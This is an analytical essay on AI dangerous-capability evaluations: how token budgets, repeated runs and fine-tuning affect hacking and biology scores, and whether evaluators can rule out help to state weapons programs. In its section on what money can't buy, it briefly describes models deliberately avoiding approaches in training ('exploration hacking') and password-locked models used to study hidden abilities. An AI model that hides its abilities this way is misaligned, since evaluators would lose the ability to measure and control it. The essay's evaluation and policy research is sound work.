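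The same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on that network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts, and mentions no fine-tuning. The network had no active defenders, and the institutes gave the model initial access. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K3, later released the weights. The institutes didn't need a seven-figure budget to show that the model could complete the attack, though a larger budget than theirs might show how much more reliable an attacker could make it.

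In biology, researchers have looked more closely at what fine-tuning can undo. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) assumes an attacker who has the weights of a specialized biology model and can fine-tune it on public data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that removing dangerous data before training weakened the targeted abilities of protein models, but the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Undoing the filtering often takes much more computing than removing refusals, so whether filtering protects a model depends on the attacker's budget.

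A repeat of OpenAI's study would also need a different point of comparison. In 2025, a model that did worse than o3 was probably below the High threshold, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. An open-weight model could now do worse than all three and still be above the threshold. Evaluators would have to compare it with the threshold itself, and OpenAI had not shared its internal version of the biology threshold even with METR.

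## How wrong is the result when the evaluator spends less than the attacker?

Tokens are the easiest part of an elicitation budget to study, because evaluators can raise the cap, rerun the same test and measure how much the score changes. AISI did this in March 2026 with the security company Irregular. Each organization tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private collection of hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI gave it a tool that condensed earlier work during the attempt, and Irregular did something similar.

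Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not solve those tasks, although the longer runs averaged only about $10. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

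Older models gained less from a larger token budget. Until late 2025, a low cap did little harm because many models lost track of their work or failed to recover from a mistake long before they ran out of tokens. AISI and Irregular did enough runs to show that the extra budget helped, but too few to measure success rates precisely.

### Longer tasks and whole attacks

A low token cap affects the longest tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon on hacking tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the most advanced models, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for another recent model. Both horizons grew six- or sevenfold, which added about 12 hours for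 the most advanced models and a little over three for the other.

If the horizon grew at the same rate along the whole curve, an evaluator with a tenth of the attacker's tokens would underestimate the length of task a model can handle by a factor of about 4.5.

The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 2-hour one. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, the longest task in the collection took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI said in May that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons. It keeps the cap to compare models over time and acknowledges that the capped results understate what models can do. Those results are reasonable for tracking progress, but a developer shouldn't use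 them to rule out a capability.

The cap also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. A developer that used the low-budget trend to decide when to test again could test too late.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed in complete attacks on two simulated networks, a corporate one with 32 steps and an industrial one with seven. On the corporate network, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with a cap of 10 million tokens. AISI found that raising the cap to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and a gain of that size would raise Opus 4.6's average to between 15 and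 16 steps.

More recent models can finish the attacks. AISI reported in May that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. No model completed the corporate attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that Mythos Preview never completed the corporate attack, although it succeeded in more than half of its attempts with a larger budget.

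### What a tenfold shortfall does to a score

AISI's finding that each doubling of tokens adds about the same number of points makes it possible to estimate the error. AISI gives a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller, or about 4.6 doublings, so

gain per doubling = (30 − 5) / log₂(25) ≈ 5.4 points.

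An attacker who can use r times as many tokens per attempt as the evaluator gains 5.4 × log₂(r) points:

| Attacker's tokens per attempt | Points gained | Attacker's success rate if the evaluator measured 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the evaluator's | 5 | 35% |
| 10 times | 18 | 48% |
| 100 times | 36 | 66% |
| 1,000 times | 54 | 84% |

In its draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to account for gaps like these but doesn't say how. A developer with a curve of this kind could set a safety margin of 18 points if it expects attackers to have ten times its tokens. The estimate of the attacker's resources can be fairly rough, because the margin would be only about 5 points too small if the attacker had 20 times the evaluator's tokens instead of ten.

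The line can't stay straight at every budget, because it would give a negative success rate below about 1 million tokens per attempt and a rate above 100% beyond about 410 billion. At AISI's average price, a 410-billion-token attempt would cost about $82,000, which a state program with $1 million to spend on the model could afford. The line must therefore bend within the range of budgets that real attackers have. If a third of the tasks were impossible for the model at any budget, its success rate could not go above 67%, which the straight line reaches at about 5.6 billion tokens.

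Performance levels off at different budgets for different models. McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models leveled off on the corporate network within 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably lacked the ability to go further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. AISI later found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. An evaluator can't safely apply one model's curve to another model, especially an older one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

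Bends also appear in work that has no perfect answer, such as making code run faster. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 such problems. At first the agents could improve faster than repeated fresh starts with the best result kept, but by the largest budgets all four were improving more slowly. On one packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens scored 264 Elo points higher than one long session, which means winning about 82% of comparisons. An attacker whose long run has stopped making progress can therefore do better by starting again.

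### What repeated failures prove

Suppose a model breaks into a system in 1% of independent runs. An evaluator who makes ten runs will see a success only about 10% of the time, while an attacker who makes 500 will almost certainly get in:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%  
1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

If each run costs $10, the evaluator has spent $100 and the attacker $5,000. The attacker's $5,000 is a quarter of what the criminal gang with $200,000 could spend on a model.

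Ten failures in a row exclude, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%. Excluding a rate of 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. As a rule of thumb, excluding a success rate of p takes about 3/p failures in a row. At $10 per run, 300 runs would cost $3,000 for a single task and about $213,000 for the 71 hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used.

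Matching the attacker's number of runs is not enough to rule out a successful attack. Suppose the attacker can make 500 runs, and the evaluator makes 500 and fails every time. The evaluator can then exclude success rates above 0.6% per run with 95% confidence. But at 0.6%, the attacker would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 runs. To show that the attacker's chance is below 50%, the evaluator would need about 2,160 runs, all failures, which is more than four times the attacker's number. Showing that it is below 10% would take about 14,200. Besides counting failures, evaluators can read the transcripts. A model that never gets past the first step is more reassuring than one that often reaches the last step before failing.

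The calculation also assumes that every run has the same chance of success, but a model may succeed every time on one task and never on another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks close to the limit of its ability, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR makes six runs per task, so some tasks that the model can sometimes complete may look impossible. A model with a 10% chance of success would fail all six runs about half the time.

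This variation matters a lot when an attacker can choose between one long run and many short ones. In AISI's hypothetical case, 50 million tokens would cover either one run with a 30% chance of success or 25 short runs that each succeed 5% of the time on average. The 25 short runs raise the chance of success to 72% if it is 5% on every task, but leave it at 5% if the model always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the others. An evaluator can tell which case is closer to the truth only by running each task many times.

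### Cost per success

Readers need the cost per success, not just the success rate, to judge whether an attacker could afford to keep trying. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes a model that exploited a badly used encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81 on average, so the cost per success was $224. On a harder task, moving through a network, the model succeeded in 4.2% of runs at about $40 each, or $965 per success. Both sums are within the $1,000 that RAND allows for an amateur working alone.

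These are averages, so an unlucky attacker would spend more. If the runs were independent, someone who spent $224 on the encryption task would have about a 64% chance of success. For a 95% chance, they would need about 175 runs, costing roughly $670.

The cost per success also depends on where the evaluator sets the cap. When AISI and Irregular calculated it at several caps on difficult challenges, it fell and then rose as the cap increased. This is because almost no runs succeed under a very low cap, while much of the money under a very high one is spent on runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. The cap with the lowest cost per success is a good choice for imitating an attacker who can retry freely. An attacker who gets only one try would accept a higher cost for a better chance of success, so the evaluator should set a higher cap in that case.

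Irregular recommends the measure for attackers who go after many targets and don't mind failing. It is much less useful for a state attacking one live system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders or cause a diplomatic incident. An attack can also cost a different amount on a defended network than on a simulated one.

If no run succeeds, evaluators can't calculate a cost per success, and Irregular asks them to report what they spent before they stopped. By the 3/p rule, the cost per success is probably more than a third of that amount, provided the failures were independent. That minimum is about $3,300 after spending $10,000, but only 67 cents after spending $2.

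### Where extra tokens buy little

Extra tokens don't always help, and on HealthBench they made almost no difference. But when McFadyen and colleagues split 10 million tokens between ten separate attempts, the success rate on a pass/fail version of the scores rose from 50% to 78%. This rate counts the best of the ten answers, which somebody has to recognize. Within a single long attempt, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user without medical knowledge might not notice which answer was better, so part of the 28-point gain depends on the user's expertise.

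The results for software are mixed. METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, with 32 million tokens per task instead of 8 million, and the model's time horizon barely changed. In an earlier test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also allowed 32 million tokens but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports a plateau in every period of model releases it examined.

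The findings may disagree partly because their curves start at different budgets. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues found gains of at most 1.3 points on the same benchmarks, but they measured from the top of the usual range, which was 7.3 million tokens or more. The age of the models may also matter, since METR tested models from 2025 and AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget.

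Much longer software tasks can use much larger budgets. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, models must rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code, using up to 10 billion tokens per attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt almost all of a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks this would take an engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. The model may have seen the original during training, and Epoch AI can't rule out that this helped. A single run on another task cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

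Assuming that a curve is about to flatten can also be a mistake in machine-learning research. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a METR researcher writing as joelbkr recalls expecting scores on a set of research tasks to level off quickly as the number of attempts grew. The scores kept rising as METR collected more data, although individual attempts usually did level off.

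AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. That would also explain why OpenAI found that gpt-oss did no better in biology when several copies voted on the answer. If this is right, a shortage of tokens distorts a hacking test much more than a test of biological knowledge. An evaluator short of money could cut the token budget for biology first and spend more on experts.

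### Which shortfalls are cheap to close?

In hacking evaluations, a shortage of tokens is usually cheap to fix. Five runs on each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 at $10 per run. With ten times the tokens at the same price per token, they would cost $35,500. That is a small expense for a company that spends $100 million on training, so it has little excuse for ruling out a capability on a budget of 2.5 million tokens. It could also report the score at several budgets, so readers could see whether the score was still rising when testing stopped.

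Repeated runs cost more, but an evaluator doesn't need 300 of them on every task. AISI's free tool optstop keeps running a test while the result is uncertain and stops once it is precise or stable enough. A few runs are enough for tasks the model already succeeds at regularly, and the budget saved can go to hundreds of runs on the tasks closest to the threshold.

There is less evidence about the effect of better scaffolds. METR found that Claude Code did no better than a simple scaffold with Opus 4.5, and that OpenAI's Codex did no better than METR's own scaffold with GPT-5. But companies build those products mainly for programmers who check in on the work, while an attacker would build a scaffold for the attack. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout, so they treat their results as a conservative lower bound.

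None of these experiments measures what an attacker gains from further training, secret data or specialist help. The figure of 5.4 points per doubling applies to tokens, not money, and a state with ten times the evaluator's budget wouldn't necessarily buy ten times the tokens. It might fine-tune the model on software flaws nobody else knows about, or have experienced hackers correct the model's mistakes. Either could raise the success rate at every token budget. An evaluator can estimate how much a shortage of tokens lowers the score by running the test at several token limits, but these studies offer no way to estimate the effect of a year of an expert team's work.

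## Can evaluators match a well-funded state program, and what follows if they cannot?

A state program is the attacker most likely to give an expert team a year with a model, and it is also the hardest attacker for evaluators to imitate. This is the basis of an objection to using capability tests to rule out help to states:

1. Evaluators can rule out a capability for an attacker only if they elicit it at least as well as that attacker could.
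2. A well-funded state has more money, expertise and private data than any evaluator, and keeps some of this secret.
3. Therefore, evaluators cannot soundly rule out a capability for a well-funded state.

The argument draws on two papers by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, researchers at MIRI. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* warns that evaluators might not match a nation state's resources and specialized expertise, and that outsiders can't easily assess a state's maximum capabilities because states classify this information. *Declare and Justify* (2024) treats adequate elicitation as an assumption that developers should have to state and defend. Neither paper goes as far as the conclusion above. Both allow that evaluators might in principle be able to assess misuse by human attackers, although the first found that evaluations in 2024 fell short.

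Even if evaluators had enough money, the secrecy of state programs would be a problem. Evaluators may well get more out of a model than some states would, since developers employ many of the people who know it best. But they couldn't show this, because they don't know how much those states could get out of it.

Attackers can also share what they learn, so a team that is given a better way to train a model for hacking may do as well as the team that found it. Evaluators can use published methods, but a state can keep its methods secret or give them only to allies. Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators watch public leaderboards and developer forums for new techniques, but acknowledge that some actors have an incentive to hide their improvements.

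Attackers also have years to work after a release. If post-training methods kept improving at the rate Anthropic informally estimated in 2024, they would use up the sixfold buffer in the company's 2023 policy in about 20 months. By the same estimate, three years of improvements would be equivalent to a 27-fold increase in training compute.

### How much does a rule-out require?

The objection's first premise is too strict. Evaluators don't need a state's budget to show that a model that can't write a working program would be useless in a sophisticated cyberattack. A rule-out is sound if

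m + g < T,

where m is the score the evaluators measured, g is the most the attacker could add to it, and T is the score at which the model becomes dangerous. Evaluators who match the attacker can expect g to be small, but they can accept a larger g if m is low enough. The objection is therefore weak for models far below a threshold and becomes stronger as models approach it.

Nobody outside a state knows what g is for that state. Even researchers working without a state's help have found very large improvements. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* reports that the 20-fold gain on CyberSecEval 2 came from GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of programming flaw. A new scaffold raised this to 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several, so g was at least 66 points in this case.

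The paper concludes from examples like this that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. For misuse, evaluators only need a limit on what people could get out of the model, which is easier to establish than a limit on everything it could do. They still need a credible estimate of g.

### Does better access make up for a smaller budget?

Barnett and Thiergart suggest that developers might justify their assumption about elicitation by giving evaluators access that attackers lack. Evaluators could use models without safety training and fine-tune them, while the public would have only a monitored interface. A state limited to ordinary accounts could spend heavily on prompts and scaffolds but couldn't train the model as it liked, so evaluators with a much smaller budget might still elicit more capability.

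This advantage lasts only while the weights are secure. Experts cited in the 2024 papers believed that determined states could steal the weights of frontier models. After a theft, the state would have the same model as the evaluators, and more money and time to work on it. A rule-out for states therefore depends on the developer's security as much as on its tests.

This reasoning risks being circular, because developers often use capability tests to decide how much security a model needs. If evaluators miss a capability that states would value, the developer may settle for weaker security. That makes theft easier, and theft would remove the advantage that was supposed to make the test reliable. To avoid this, a developer would have to protect the weights against states before relying on the test, whatever its result.

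### Would a state need the model?

A state with experienced hackers or weapons scientists may have little to gain from an AI model. If so, evaluators don't need to match an elicitation effort that the state would never make.

This reply fails if a model exceeds human abilities. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, it can also fail for a weaker model that automates dangerous work at scale. A hundred skilled hackers may learn nothing from such a model, but a state program could spend $1 million to run it 100,000 times, which would take little of the hackers' time.

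By 2026 there was evidence that some states wanted help from frontier models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cited US intelligence agencies' view that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs, which Anthropic thought frontier models without safeguards could accelerate. In September, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026), the company blocked scientists whose use "could support biological weapons development". These reports make it hard to assume that state-backed researchers would ignore Claude, though they don't show that any of these users was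 building a weapon, or how much Claude helped.

The reply is most plausible for the strongest states, which already have the experts and can build their own models. It is least plausible for a state that has money and a weapons program but lacks a few rare specialists. Such a state could afford serious elicitation and would have strong reason to try it.

### What money can't buy

A state's budget may make its advantage look larger than it is, because training can fail to bring out an ability however much it costs. Redwood Research describes several ways this can happen:

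- **Imitation:** Training on human examples may teach a model to work like a person when another approach would suit it better. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did.
- **Grading:** If graders can't recognize a very good answer, they may reward a worse one, and the model may learn to exploit their mistakes.
- **Exploration:** Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. A model that deliberately avoids a promising approach may never learn to use it, which researchers call exploration hacking.
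- **Indirect learning:** A model might be able to learn over a month of work only because it had learned over shorter periods in training. Developers may have no practical way to train the longer skill directly, or to force a reluctant model to show it.

States face these problems too, so ten times the budget may bring much less than ten times the benefit. But the problems weaken the evaluators' argument more than they reduce the state's chance of success. When a training run fails, evaluators can't be sure whether the model lacks the ability or the training was poor. The state doesn't have to prove anything about the model, so it needs only one method that works.

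Money can also reduce some of these problems. Redwood Research points out that a person can spend a week constructing or grading an action that an AI agent takes in five minutes. At that rate, five evaluators could produce 20 very good training examples in four weeks, while a state with 100 experts could produce about 5,000 in a year.

Elicitation may become easier as developers train models to work as agents from the start, which would reduce the need for special scaffolds. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* raises this possibility but calls it very uncertain, and the evidence since then is mixed. METR found that some commercial scaffolds did no better than simple ones, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on one automated test of AI research. A state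 that found a similarly effective scaffold for hacking would have no reason to publish it.

### Anthropic's rule-out for state programs

Anthropic tried such a rule-out when it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its policy at the time included a threshold called CBRN-4, which a model would cross if it could substantially help "moderately-resourced state programs" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The help might be new weapon designs, much faster work or far lower technical barriers.

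Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said it had "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about this. The model scored too high on automated biology tests for them to rule out much, so the company relied mainly on expert red teams and on trials comparing people with and without the model.

In a trial of creative biology, participants with the model did about twice as well as those without it, but the expert judges didn't broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In a virology trial, groups with the model made significantly fewer critical errors. The model still made mistakes that would have ruined the protocols, and it was slightly less helpful than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The red teams found the model useful for reviewing research and brainstorming, but not consistently useful for new biological problems.

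Anthropic made a serious effort at elicitation. It gave the model tools and scaffolds, improved the prompts after studying failures, tested helpful-only versions and reported the highest automated score any version achieved. But its summary of these methods doesn't include fine-tuning the model for weapons work, which a state with the weights could spend months trying. The tests are therefore better evidence about experts who use the model than about a state that retrains it.

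Anthropic also ran no specific tests of chemical risk for its policy, and left nuclear and radiological risks to a government partner. It attributed some of its uncertainty to restrictions on information, which limited what it knew about the attackers, the capabilities they would need and the harm that could follow. This supports the objection's claim about secrecy, especially since Anthropic had good reason to find a way around the restrictions.

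Anthropic was not certain that the model fell below the CBRN-4 threshold, but it released the model with the safeguards it had designed for weaker attackers, instead of those it would have required above the threshold. It would have used the same safeguards if it had been confident.

### What the later system cards claim

Anthropic later replaced CBRN-4 with CB-2, a threshold concerning new chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models* gives an earlier definition of CB-2, which required that a model significantly help attackers, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. That definition would cover many state programs, but its example is no longer a state.

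In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These judgments are compatible because CB-2 covers only new weapons of extraordinary destructiveness. A state that wanted to produce a known weapon faster might gain a lot from a model judged to be below the threshold.

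Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, recorded another change to the threshold. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described CB-2 as "functionally replacing rare expert talent", the lack of which it considers the main obstacle to developing new weapons. This wording appears to set a higher threshold, since a model could help a team greatly without replacing its rarest experts. Anthropic judged, again with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet it.

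An outside review of that decision, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes how much the evidence depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such tests are probably the best way to find out whether a model can replace an expert, but they are hard to scale up to match a state program's effort. Recruiting ten times as many virologists is harder than running ten times as many hacking attempts, which an evaluator can do overnight.

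EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI has therefore stopped trying to rule out Critical, its highest level, for hacking. It still tries to rule it out for biology, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate set of evaluations for that level. But according to Zhang's survey, OpenAI's policy does not list states among the attackers it considers for biological and chemical weapons, so when OpenAI rates a model below Critical, it is not claiming that a state program would gain nothing from it.

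Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework mentions well-resourced states only in connection with cyberattacks, so if an evaluation under it found that a Google model poses little weapons risk, that finding would not cover state programs.

### Claiming less, or setting the threshold lower

Evaluators can respond to the objection by making no claim about states. They can test what novices and criminal groups could do with a model, since they can match those groups' resources, and report that the results apply only to those groups. Goemans and colleagues recommend evaluating at least the easiest ways to cause harm. They argue that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.

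Whether a model's failure on easy tasks is evidence about what a state could do with it depends on how hard the evaluators tried to make it succeed. Limited elicitation may be enough to show that a novice couldn't use the model for a simple attack, but a state might train the same model until it could carry out that attack. To learn about states from easy tasks, evaluators would have to use the best elicitation available. A model that still failed would probably be far below the level at which a state would find it useful.

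A narrower claim leaves the risk from stronger attackers unassessed. A reader could also easily mistake "a novice could not do this" for "this model is safe". The narrower claim may not even hold for weaker attackers, because a state could pass its methods to a terrorist group it supports.

Alternatively, a developer can keep the claim about states but act when the model reaches a lower score, as Goemans and colleagues suggest for states with private vulnerability data. If the threshold is conservative enough, the model will still fall short of real danger after a state improves it. They recommend the same precaution against improvements that attackers keep secret.

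Nobody knows how conservative a threshold needs to be. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo would have become dangerous once it could exploit half of the buffer overflows. An evaluator using the original scaffold would have needed a threshold of 5% or less to flag it. A threshold that low would also have flagged many harmless models, and their developers would have had to pay for safeguards, delay their releases or turn away legitimate users.

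A lower threshold also becomes less useful as models improve. Opus 4.6 had already passed most of Anthropic's automated biology tests, so Anthropic would have learned nothing new by lowering the pass marks. It would have needed harder tests, which in biology often means more trials with people.

### Estimating what a state could add

Developers could set a safety margin more precisely if they could estimate g. The previous section's calculation does this for tokens by extending the trend in a model's scores to a larger budget. Developers could do something similar with training data by fine-tuning the model on a quarter, half and all of their examples. If the score were still rising when they used all the examples, a state with more data could probably raise it further.

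This would work only if the state's data were similar to the developer's. Ten thousand more practice puzzles would probably continue the trend, but the model might learn something from a thousand secret flaws in real software that it couldn't learn from the puzzles.

Developers can also test their elicitation methods on models with a known hidden ability. Redwood Research describes experiments in which researchers train a model to perform badly unless its prompt contains a password, then try to recover the ability without the password. If they recover only 80% of the original performance, they have some idea of how much their methods might miss in other models. But the researchers trained in the weakness themselves, and a natural one might behave differently. They also can't use this test to check for abilities that nobody has seen the model use.

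Governments could help most with these estimates because they know things that companies don't. States keep some methods of attack secret for national security, so Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities. For nuclear and radiological risks, Anthropic already depends on the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy and its formal partner since February 2024. The agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

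A similar arrangement could produce an estimate of g. A government team could fine-tune a model on secret data and tell the developer only how many points the score rose. This would keep the data secret and give the developer a margin based on a real state's resources. But the public would have to trust the number, and a government knows its own methods better than a rival's. An agency that uses secret vulnerabilities in its own operations might also refuse to risk exposing them in a test.

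Published government tests haven't been this ambitious. The assessment of Kimi K3, for example, mentioned no fine-tuning.

Outside testers bring independence and specialist knowledge, but usually have very little time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes its work on an unreleased version of the model with no biological safeguards. SecureBio received access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

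SecureBio found a weakness in the safeguards during those 18 days. In a test that asked for help evading the screening of DNA orders, an early version of the model rarely refused when OpenAI's separate filters were turned off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The result was valuable, but 18 days of testing can't replicate a year of work by a state program.

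Testers embedded in a company for months would face less time pressure and could see how the model was trained. They would be well placed to judge whether the company had made a serious effort and described it accurately. But they would still have only the company's data and budget, so they would do little to close the gap with a state.

### Assuming that the model is dangerous

If evaluators can't estimate g, a developer can stop trying to prove that the model lacks the capability and act as if it has it. OpenAI did this in August 2026. After only a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. The uncertainty was enough to justify action, so OpenAI didn't have to match a state's effort first.

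OpenAI later confirmed the Critical rating. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model widely with stronger protections. More elicitation could still show how dangerous the model is, but the release decision no longer depended on showing that it was safe without safeguards.

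The main burden of broad safeguards falls on legitimate users. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut the blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that the original safeguards had stopped much harmless work.

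Anthropic also offers the same underlying model in two forms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations can apply for access to Mythos. This makes the safeguards less of a burden on approved researchers, but Anthropic has to check who applicants are, and a state could try to get access through a university or company that looks legitimate.

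Safeguards can make it less important to be certain that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold but kept the biological safeguards on Fable, the public version. If that judgement was wrong, an attacker using Fable would still have had to get past the safeguards.

But somebody has to test whether the safeguards would stop a state, and the original objection applies to that test too, because a state can spend more than the red team on finding ways through. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Its September disclosure shows that it can catch some state-backed users, but does not show how many it misses.

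Developers are still in a better position when they rely on safeguards than when they try to prove that a model lacks a capability. They can watch for attacks, close accounts and improve a filter after it fails, and they can make the red team's job easier to compensate for its smaller budget. None of this helps against a state that has stolen the weights. A developer that relies on safeguards therefore needs security that would stop the most capable operations on RAND's scale.

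Barnett and Thiergart propose a stricter rule. Developers would publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, and outside experts would review them. Development of high-risk systems would have to stop unless the assumptions hold "with very high probability". If regulators applied this rule to state attackers today, they would probably stop most frontier development, because few companies could show that their elicitation was adequate and their weights were safe from theft. The rule would prevent companies from presenting weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability as proof of safety, but a state could still develop its own models.

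### Why open weights are the hardest case

When a developer publishes a model's weights, evaluators lose the advantage of better access. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* puts it, attackers are then on "essentially the same footing as the evaluators". A state can fine-tune the model on secret data in its own buildings without the developer knowing, and it doesn't have to steal the weights or hide behind ordinary accounts to do so.

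The developer can also no longer rely on safeguards or withdraw the model after a bad result. Goemans and colleagues note that monitoring may not catch harm from modified copies in time, and that a safety case for an open model therefore needs more foresight. Before release, the developer has to choose a safety margin that will cover years of other people's improvements.

Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A developer can partly make up for this with a closed model by monitoring it after release, but the decision to release an open model depends almost entirely on the tests. Zhang adds that government bodies recognize restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding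 when to use them.

A state program with secret data and much more money could go further than the attacker simulated in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, so the study doesn't establish what a state could do with the model.

How much a release helps a state depends on what the state already has. A state that can train its own frontier model may gain little, and any state can already download earlier open models. The greatest concern is a state that has a weapons program and can afford extensive fine-tuning, but can't build a comparable model itself. If a new model is well ahead of existing open models and close to a threshold, its developer can keep it from such a state only by withholding the weights and protecting them from theft. Withholding the weights would also deprive researchers and defenders of the model, and would achieve little if another company published a comparable one a few months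 later.
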